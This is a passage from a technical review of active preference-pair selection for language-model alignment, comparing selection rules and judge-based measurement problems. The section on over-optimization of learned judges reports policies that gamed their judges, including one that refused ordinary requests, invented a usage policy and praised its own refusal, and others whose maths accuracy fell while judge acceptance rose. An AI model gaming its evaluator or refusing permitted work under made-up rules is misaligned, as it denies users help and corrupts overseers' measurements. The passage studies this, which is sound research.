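|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3 ± 12.4 | 87.5 ± 6.7 | −1.3 ± 1.6 | −0.4 ± 0.7 |
| Beaver | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2 ± 4.9 | 60.5 ± 6.0 | 0.0 ± 0.9 | −0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 ± 38.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
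| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 ± 1.3 | 96.7 ± 1.4 | −5.3 ± 1.5 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 ± 2.8 | 72.7 ± 2.2 | +0.2 ± 0.1 | −0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +1.2 ± 0.1 | +0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6 ± 2.9 | 72.7 ± 1.0 | +0.3 ± 0.6 | +0.2 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | +0.1 ± 0.2 | +1.2 ± 0.2 |
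| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 | +0.3 ± 0.1 | +0.8 ± 0.1 |

Some of these differences are unreliable. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, APL's average win rate is 21 points higher than random selection's, but this could easily be chance, because each method had three runs and the standard deviations were about 20 points. The 19-point advantage of random selection for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini is much more reliable, because the runs varied by only about one point.

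Each method had the higher win rate in six of the 12 harmlessness settings. Random selection was ahead in five of the six helpfulness settings and in six of the nine for general instructions. Oh and colleagues conclude that APL offers little to no benefit, but with the strongest labellers it did worse than that. In all six settings with a GPT-5 model as the labeller, random selection had the higher win rate, by 3 to 19 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, the results were:

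| Labeller | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

With two of the three labellers, training on 10,000 labels chosen by APL did not improve the policy over its starting model. Random selection improved it only modestly, so perhaps no set of pairs would have helped much.

### Collapses in capability and the cost of selection

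APL looked better on harmlessness when training went badly wrong. With random selection, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy when Beaver supplied the labels and 12.4 when DeBERTa did, but it lost almost nothing with APL. The large standard deviations suggest that a single run accounted for most of each average loss. For example, an average loss of 9.6 with a standard deviation of 15.9 fits one run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed.

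High win rates in these settings are poor evidence of good responses, because a collapsed policy can be useless and still win comparisons. In one case with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response length fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The policy's win rate according to Beaver still rose above 70%. A Llama-3.2-3B policy trained on DeBERTa's labels answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election.

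Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may reduce the variation between runs in fragile settings, but their results on general instructions weaken this idea. On that task, APL and random selection each lost more than nine points on average in three of nine settings. In one setting, Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, only APL had such a loss. Across all three tasks, random selection had losses this large in six of 27 settings and APL in three. If each loss reflects a single bad run, random selection had six bad runs out of 81 and APL had three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

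With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, APL preserved benchmark accuracy slightly better than random selection for all three models but had lower win rates. One possible reason is that APL's pairs changed the policy less. Comparing APL and random selection at equal KL divergence from the starting model would test this.

APL was also much slower. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, a ratio of 20.2. Whether this matters depends on the price of a label. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, as the training settings imply, APL adds about 2.7 seconds of computing per label, or about a third of a cent at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. That would be trivial next to the price of a human judgement but could exceed the price of a label from a small reward model. The slowdown is therefore a weaker objection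 to APL than its win rates.

### Whether the result extends beyond APL

These experiments test one selection rule, which is a poor substitute for uncertainty-guided exploration. APL has no ensemble or other way to distinguish missing knowledge from disagreement among raters. Its entropy step measures how varied the policy's responses are, and they can vary widely even if the policy has learned what raters want, because a prompt such as a request for a short poem has many good answers. Its second step picks the pairs on which the policy is most confident.

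Muldrew and colleagues' original tests also used far fewer labels, at most 768, while Oh and colleagues used 10,000 and reported the final policies. On film reviews, the margin rule's lead over random selection shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768, although on Reddit posts it was still growing at 512. An early advantage for APL could therefore have disappeared before the final measurement. Plotting win rates over the first thousand labels would show whether it did.

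Response length may be another problem. APL sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens, so a 200-token response has ten times the entropy of a 20-token one if each token is equally unpredictable. Margins also tend to grow with length. This hardly matters for film reviews or summaries, which are fairly short, but on general instructions APL could use many of its labels on prompts with long answers. Dividing entropy and margin by response length would test this.

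Oh and colleagues instead attribute their result to pretraining. They argue that it has already given modern models most of the knowledge they need, so preference learning mainly adjusts style. On this account, the current policy's responses are varied and relevant enough that training on random pairs works nearly as well as training on selected ones. This fits the bandit prediction that selection adds little when good responses are common, as well as Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which APL's advantage shrank as model size increased.

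But a rich supply of responses would make the two methods perform equally, which doesn't explain why APL did worse with every GPT-5 labeller. In those settings, APL must have chosen pairs that were less useful than average, so its selection rule is at least part of the problem. SEA's advantage at every model size also suggests that random pairs left room for improvement, although its larger candidate pool and synthetic labels may account for some of the gain.

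Researchers could test the explanation by giving the selection rule information it would not normally have. Because the labellers are models, researchers could get labels for every candidate pair, train briefly on different subsets and find the ones that improve the policy most. If even these subsets were hardly better than random ones, selection would be failing because of the supply of responses, but if they were much better, a better rule could still succeed.

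Another test could compare random selection and APL on fresh responses, on old responses from the starting model, and on a set with many near-duplicates. If Oh and colleagues are right, APL should do better relative to random selection as the supply of candidate responses gets poorer. Adding an ensemble method such as infomax to each comparison, with the same candidate pool, would show whether the result applies to uncertainty-guided selection. The largest model Oh and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the same would hold at 70 billion or more.

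## Response diversity and quality gaps as selection rules

Some rules for choosing response pairs don't require an uncertainty estimate. A developer can raise the sampling temperature, take responses from several models, pair the best response in a pool with the worst, or favour good responses that the policy rarely generates. These rules make the labelled pairs more varied or the contrasts clearer, so they could explain gains that papers attribute to exploration.

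### A second source of responses

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives a theoretical reason to draw the two responses in a pair from different policies. One is the current best policy. The other, called the enhancer, should differ from it in ways that make the comparison informative, while keeping the KL divergence between them moderate. Nobody can compute the ideal enhancer for a large network, so the paper suggests substitutes. A developer can use older checkpoints or different temperatures, as Anthropic and Meta did, or take the best of n samples from the current policy. With n = 8, the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the current policy is at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2.

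The paper's main experiment used the starting model as the second source. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requests for help and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. Offline DPO used 77,000 labelled pairs. The other version used 25,000 of those pairs and added 52,000 new labels over three rounds, comparing responses from the current policy and the starting model. It reached an average reward of 2.67, while offline DPO reached 2.15.

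A third method achieved most of that gain without new labels. It trained a reward model on the offline pairs and used it to select new responses in stages, each closer to the policy that was best under the reward model. It reached 2.59, 85% of the way from offline DPO to the version with new labels.

The experiment had no version that drew both responses from the current policy, so we can't tell whether the second source helped. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) made that comparison on two sets of prompts. The table gives win rates against the starting model after three rounds, with standard deviations over three runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

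| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting model | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

Using the starting model as a second source made almost no difference on one set of prompts and gave slightly worse results on the other. The mixture beat ordinary on-policy pairs by 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the smaller gain is within the variation between runs. Shi and colleagues report larger gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points because they compare the mixture with pairs from the starting model. Using fresh on-policy pairs alone accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points.

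The mixture combines ordinary on-policy pairs with pairs from two altered policies. One exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other lies halfway between the starting model and the current policy. If training has raised a response's probability from 1% to 4%, the first gives it a weight of 8% and the second 2%, before rescaling. The resulting pairs tend to have a wider gap in implied reward.

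With ordinary sampling, the policy learns wide reward gaps slowly, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there and the gradient is small. Drawing such pairs more often lets it learn all the reward differences at about the same speed. For an idealised problem with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues prove that the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with a mixture of samplers. After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. They describe optimisation speed when preferences are known exactly, so they don't imply a similar reduction in the number of labels needed. In their language-model experiment, Shi and colleagues also trained on the reward model's win probabilities instead of single random labels, which removed most of the noise that a real rater would add.

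### Rare good responses

A higher temperature makes responses more varied but can also make them worse. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The model's output used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, because quality fell sharply.

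DivPO changes which responses form a training pair. The model writes a pool of responses, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then pairs the rarest response from those near the top of the reward range with the most common one from those near the bottom. A response can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability or because it uses words that few others in the pool contain. If each group contains only one response, the rule becomes ordinary best-against-worst pairing.

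In one task, the model invented people. On average, 24% of the starting model's names, cities and occupations were distinct. Online DPO reduced this to 9%, and online DivPO raised it to 54%, with similar scores from a separate reward model. In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO's answers were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4% lower.

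Longer stories showed the same trade-off. With a mild setting, DivPO's stories contained 4% more unique words than DPO's, and their reward was only slightly lower, at 0.1625 compared with 0.1638. With the broadest setting, they contained 30% more unique words, but their reward was 0.1528, below the 0.1609 of the model without this training.

With offline DPO, 20% of the invented details were distinct, more than twice the share with online DPO. DivPO counters the loss of variety in online training, so it could keep the candidate pool useful without measuring uncertainty. However, Lanchantin and colleagues did not test whether it reduces the number of labels needed, and the rule requires a score for every response in the pool. In the story task, that meant scoring 100 responses per prompt, which is practical for a reward model but not for human raters.

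*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) avoids labelling every response by first choosing a small subset, such as two, for diversity and quality. *DIVE* (2025) reports that the trained model's diversity depends more on the diversity of the training pairs than on that of the whole pool. Its method first removes extreme outliers, since a rule that only maximises variety may pick responses that are unusual because they are bad.

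### Learning from two weak responses

A clear difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even when both are worse than what it already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this using the number of bold section headings in a response as an artificial measure of quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

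Under the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO, a trained policy can show a good feature more often than the winning responses it learned from. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses have the feature, compared with 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers. DPO multiplies the weight of responses with the feature by 1.5^(1/β) and the weight of those without it by (2/3)^(1/β). The trained policy then has the feature in 69% of its responses if β is 1, and in more than 99.9% if β is 0.1.

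Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had collected responses from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always treated the larger model's response as the winner. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o agreed with the assumed winner in 80.5% of the pairs. The new recipe used no labels, so the improvement did not come from active exploration.

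They also built 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of seven sizes. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better winning responses helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, and made little difference after that. This limits Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of winning responses matters most.

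Training on two of the datasets made the policy worse. Both paired winning responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with losing responses from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. During training, both the winning and losing responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, because even the losing responses were much better than its own.

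The losing response can also be too bad to make a useful pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted responses by their position in each prompt's reward distribution and compared 21 ways of pairing them. Losing responses two standard deviations below the mean reward worked best. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 30 samples falls at about that point, while the worst of 1,000 falls about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. Pairing the best response with the worst may therefore become less useful as the pool grows, if the worst responses have faults that the policy rarely shows.

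### What a label teaches at different gaps

Suppose one response has a true reward 0.2 higher than another's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 55% of labels will favor the better response, compared with 95% if the gap is 3. At the start of DPO training, every label has equal weight in moving the model towards the response it favors. Of 100 labels on pairs with the small gap, about 55 move the model in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one, for a net of 10 in the right direction, compared with 90 for pairs with the large gap.

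Estimating the reward is a different problem, because a label carries less information about the size of the gap when the outcome is almost certain. If p is the probability that the better response wins, that information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the small gap and 0.05 for the large one. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 16 labels for the small gap and 89 for the large one.

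The best pairs for estimating reward can therefore differ from the best pairs for training a policy, although p(1 − p) is only part of the calculation. A reward model also generalises from the features in which two responses differ, and responses with a wide gap usually differ more. Suppose reward depends on one feature, with a weight of 1. The information a comparison gives about that weight is the squared gap times p(1 − p). This is 0.01 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.41 for a gap of 3, with a peak at a gap of about 2.4. Wide gaps can therefore be useful for training a reward model too, until they are so wide that the outcome is almost certain.

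This explains why a rule that finds good responses can produce poor training pairs. The SEA paper points out that as double Thompson sampling improves, both responses in its pairs become good and the quality gap between them shrinks, which weakens DPO's updates.

### Nine rules on one pool of responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich, ICML 2026) is the broadest comparison of these rules. It collected responses from 30 open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model predicted each response's reward and how uncertain that prediction was. For each batch of 64 prompts, a rule picked one pair of responses per prompt, a large Qwen model judged them, and the ensemble trained on the results.

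Four of the nine rules don't use the ensemble:

- Random selection picks any two of the 30 responses.
- The UltraFeedback rule, named after the public dataset, has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three.
- Best-against-worst has the judge score all 30.
- The Qwen pairing always prefers the response of a 32-billion-parameter model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, without a judge.

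Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from work on dueling bandits. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and compares it with the rival it is least certain to beat.

Two additional rules select pairs with wide gaps in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. In the earlier example with four responses, DRTS would compare A or B with C or D.

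The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on each finished dataset, and separately trained a new reward model on it. The benchmark gain is the increase in the average score across school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, which started at 0.506. RewardBench 2 tests how well a reward model judges responses, including their factuality, mathematics and safety. The judge assigned the quality scores, which range from 1 to 5.

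| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Winner's quality | Loser's quality | Benchmark gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best-against-worst | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen pairing | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Infomax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
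| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

All three dueling-bandit rules produced worse policies than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good. Infomax mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality made the ensemble uncertain. The four rules with the widest quality gaps between paired responses produced the four best policies.

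The pattern for reward models is different. Infomax did better than random selection by only 0.019, which is within the 0.02 that the researchers treat as noise. The Qwen pairing did worst by far. It always compares the same two models, so a reward model can learn to recognise the larger model's style instead of judging quality in general.

Double Thompson sampling also did worse than random selection here, so a close outcome alone doesn't make a pair useful for a reward model. The method's pairs contain few poor responses, so the reward model learns little about what makes a response bad. The method succeeded with a fixed language model in the Gemini Nano experiment, but there the reward model only had to find the best of 100 responses. Training on comparisons among good responses helps more with that task than with a broad test of judgement.

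DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed fewer labels. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of the pairs they selected trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. AlpacaEval 2 contributes heavily to the average gain across the four benchmarks, but averaged over the other three, DRTS still gained 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

### Contrast without uncertainty

The results do not show that DRTS succeeded because of exploration. Best-against-worst, which uses no uncertainty estimate, achieved most of the same gain. It also beat DRTS on all three of the other prompt collections, with benchmark gains of 0.108 versus 0.101, 0.125 versus 0.088, and 0.138 versus 0.107. The ensemble's main contribution was to find pairs similar to those chosen by best-against-worst with two judged responses per prompt instead of 30.

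A single reward model might have done that as well. The ensemble was built on a model already trained to judge responses, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* does not test a rule that simply pairs the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Testing one would show whether drawing random rewards from the ensemble's range of uncertainty helps.

The active rules also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers tried up to 12 ensemble settings for each rule and kept the one that scored best on the same benchmarks, while random selection has no such settings. When they repeated the process with five random seeds, the average benchmark gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice that of random selection. On RewardBench 2, however, DRTS averaged 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as random selection's single result of 0.278. The evidence that these rules improve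 policies trained with DPO is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve reward models.

### Other losses and smaller pools

The researchers also trained policies on the same datasets with IPO and with SimPO, a loss that needs no reference policy and adjusts for response length. The table gives the mean benchmark gains.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
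| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| Best-against-worst | +0.111 | +0.151 | +0.148 |
| Qwen pairing | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DRTS was the best rule under IPO and tied for best under SimPO, but its lead over random selection shrank from 0.081 under DPO to 0.035 under IPO and 0.015 under SimPO. The SimPO lead is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. Switching from DPO to SimPO on random pairs added 0.120, more than any selection rule added under DPO, though most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. So random pairs contained a lot of useful information that was lost when training with DPO as tuned here. However, random selection needed a large dataset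 to do this well, while DRTS and DeltaUCB reached their best results with far fewer pairs.

Infomax with IPO failed in a different way. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero, so training had clearly broken the model.

The size of the pool mattered less than its range of quality. The researchers repeated DRTS with DPO on four pools:

| Models in the pool | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|
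| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

When the pool contained only the largest models, DRTS had few poor responses to use as losers. Its pairs may also have resembled the harmful ones in Geng and colleagues' experiment, where both responses were much better than the policy's own. A pool of ten models with a wide range of quality kept 80% of the gain from the full pool.

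A smaller pool matters in practice because generating responses takes the most compute in this method. Writing all 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, and judging them all took another 600. Judging only two per prompt would take about 40, and running the selection rule and training the ensemble took 32.

None of these pools is on-policy, because the 30 models don't include the one being trained and the researchers generated every response before selection began. The experiment therefore can't show how the rules compare when the candidates come from a policy that improves during training. Samples from a single policy probably vary much less in quality than responses from models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so there would be fewer wide gaps to select. Running the same nine rules on 30 samples from the current policy would show how much of DRTS's advantage remains.

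## Measurement problems the experiments share

Most researchers, including Lin and colleagues, use a reward model or an AI judge as the rater to avoid the cost of human labels. Often the same model supplies the training labels and scores the trained policy, as in the work of Asghari and colleagues and of Oh and colleagues.

### One judge for labels and scores

When the same model labels the training preferences and judges the final policy, the final score measures how well the policy has learned that model's preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge's score is the sum of real quality and a bonus for confident phrasing. Random selection raises quality by 1.0 and the bonus by 0.2, for a total of 1.2. An active rule raises quality by 0.9 and the bonus by 0.6, for a total of 1.5. The active rule scores higher even though its responses are worse. Using the same judge for both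 methods doesn't cancel the error, because a method that learns the judge's preferences faster may also learn its mistakes faster.

The error is probably largest for the responses that exploration is meant to find, because a simulated rater is trained on labels for existing responses and is least reliable on unusual ones. New labels from the rater can correct a reward model's mistakes but not the rater's own, since the new labels repeat them.

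A judge can also hide a real gain. If it picks the wrong response at random in 25% of pairs, two methods with true win rates of 60% and 70% appear to have rates of 55% and 60%, which halves the difference. Gains also disappear when both methods score close to the judge's maximum.

*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Three reward models scored the same policies against the same starting model. Every method used the same number of annotations. λ is a setting in the paper's method for choosing which responses to annotate.

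| Training pairs | OASST | Eurus | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, best sampling setting | 59.9% | 57.9% | 56.2% |
| Best against worst of 8 | 60.6% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| Diverse responses, λ = 0.5 | 59.2% | 60.3% | 56.4% |
| Diverse responses, λ = 1 | 62.4% | 60.3% | 57.0% |

With λ at 1, the method's gain over random pairs is about 2.5 points under two of the judges and 0.8 under the third. With λ at 0.5, it scores lower than random pairs under OASST but 2.4 points higher under Eurus. An experiment with only one of these judges could therefore have found the method either better or worse than random pairs, depending on the judge.

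### Over-optimization of learned judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used separate judges for training and scoring. They took a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. They then used the small judges to train policies by reinforcement learning. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

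Judges that reasoned before scoring could still be fooled, although the gold-standard scores kept rising too, which made the problem seem solved. When the researchers read the outputs of one policy trained with such a judge, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. The same trick worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge and different prompts, where the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above several much stronger models. A second AI judge is therefore a useful check but not a sufficient one. The trick appeared in all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers read, so even a small sample read by people would have revealed it.

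A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show whether it is safe to train against. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge written scoring criteria, which raised its agreement with the gold standard to 89.7 out of 100. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had almost the same agreement, 89.3, but gold-standard scores fell for policies trained against the first judge and rose for those trained against the second. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the Qwen judge the researchers chose, but using the Skywork model's scores as labels produced much worse policies in early tests.

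School mathematics allows a stricter check because the answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges that saw a solution but not the correct answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. With a weak 1-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy fell to 2% and acceptance rose to 100%.

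Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with correct answers, so using judges can't explain why it didn't improve, though it can explain why its accuracy fell.

Neither experiment involved active selection, and both trained policies against a fixed judge, mostly without a KL penalty. They show that the risk exists but not how often it affected comparisons between selection rules. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the gold-standard scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so shorter experiments may have ended before a policy could learn such a trick.

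### Length, familiarity and randomness

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several known biases of AI judges, which can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, its length, or its resemblance to their own writing.

Length bias can affect training as well as scoring. If a judge overrates long answers, a rule that looks for wide quality gaps will tend to pair long answers with short ones, and training on those pairs teaches the policy to write more. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rates for length, but raw win rates from a reward model have no such adjustment. *FSPO* (2025), a paper on a method for personalising models, controlled length more directly in its human study by asking the baseline model to write about 250 words, the average length of the FSPO model's answers. Experiments on active selection could do the same, or at least report average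 lengths next to win rates.

The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* may have favored its own responses and those of related models. It was one of the 30 models whose responses it scored, and seven others came from the same Qwen family. The mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks provide some protection against this possible bias, because they don't depend on that judge's preferences.

A policy can also appear to improve just by becoming less random. In two of Wang's runs, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points in 50 steps, but accuracy hardly changed when the policies always chose the most likely next token. The policies had mostly learned to give their best existing answers more consistently. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by always choosing the most likely token when they compare the trained policy with its starting model.

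### Little evidence from human raters

Some experiments use real human labels but replay them from an existing dataset. With replayed labels, Gleave and Irving found no significant gain over random selection, while Melo and colleagues found that their method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels. Replay can't test a rule that chooses among new responses, because nobody has labelled them.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports the largest live test, with 960 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its method, UserAlign, uses a few comparisons to find the response a particular person likes best. The researchers compared it with random selection and one other method, using fixed pools of 20 responses or 40 images per question. The gains seen with simulated users carried over to people. This is encouraging for active selection in general, but the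 experiment didn't train a language model, which is a much harder problem than finding one person's favourite in a small pool.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) also collected live comparisons, from 41 people in its text study, but used them to choose among existing models. *PRISM-X* (2026) had 530 people judge models trained on preferences that they and others had given earlier, so human evaluation on that scale is practical, but the study didn't compare ways of selecting pairs.

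A direct test would have people label actively and randomly chosen pairs while a language model trains, and have other people judge the results. No such test seems to have been published. It would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per comparison, or $1 per label at an assumed wage of $12 an hour. Three runs of each method with 5,000 labels per run would need $30,000 of labels. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* project used about 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost more than six times as much even at $1 an hour.

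Human raters would also introduce problems that simulated raters don't have. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, because raters could check copied text quickly. Active selection could make this worse by choosing pairs that take longer to judge. In Asghari and colleagues' example about gold ownership, infomax chose two multi-paragraph answers. If the chosen pairs take twice as long to judge, halving the number of labels saves no rater time.

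Human raters also take longer than a simulator, which returns labels at once. Even 64 people working in parallel, at five minutes per label, would need about 26 hours to rate the roughly 310 batches behind Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving. Melo and colleagues choose large batches partly because frequent updates are impractical in large labelling projects.

### Equal labels and unequal costs

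Two methods with the same number of labels can differ widely in how much text they generate. Suppose that an active method needs half as many labels as a passive one but generates 16 candidates per prompt instead of two. With an invented price of a tenth of a cent per response, the costs are:

| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Responses generated | 40,000 | 160,000 |
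| Cost of generation | $40 | $160 |
| Total with human labels at $1 each | $20,040 | $10,160 |
| Total with AI labels at $0.002 each | $80 | $180 |

The active method costs about half as much with human labels and more than twice as much with AI labels. The costs are equal when a label costs 1.2 cents. More generally, if a method generates m candidates per label and needs s times fewer labels than a passive method, the break-even price of a label is

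price of one response × (m − 2s) / (s − 1)

With 16 candidates and an eightfold saving in labels, the break-even price is zero, because both methods generate the same number of responses.

Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving in labels with infomax, which also generates fewer responses in total than offline training. Their online versions generate 32 responses per label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for an unlabelled one. Their offline version generates about four, two for the label and two for updating the policy. To reach the same win rate, infomax needs about 640,000 responses and offline training about 800,000. Infomax also requires training an ensemble, which these counts leave out.

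The comparison between infomax and plain online training is cleaner, because both generate 16 candidates for each labelled prompt and use the same rules for the other training pairs. Plain online training labels two of the 16 at random. The infomax version has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues report that a larger head didn't help the other versions. The difference between the two curves is therefore probably due mainly to how the labelled pair was chosen.

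A fixed labelling budget can also force a choice between more prompts and more responses per prompt. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment* tests a method that annotates 128 responses to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst. For the same number of annotations, this method covered only a 64th as many prompts as random pairing, and its win rate under OASST was 51.6%, barely better than the starting model's. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, pairing the best with the worst of 30 responses looks much stronger, partly because the comparison fixes the number of prompts rather than the number of annotations.

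An equal label count also leaves out extra gradient steps, synthetic labels such as SEA's, and the time APL spends choosing pairs.

The effect of tuning is harder to measure. *ActiveUltraFeedback* chose each active rule's ensemble settings separately for policy training and reward-model training. The best policy and reward-model results may therefore come from different datasets, and a developer who collects only one shouldn't expect both. Asghari and colleagues developed all four versions of their method by trial and error, so their comparison also depends on how much effort went into each.

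### Few runs and favourable readings

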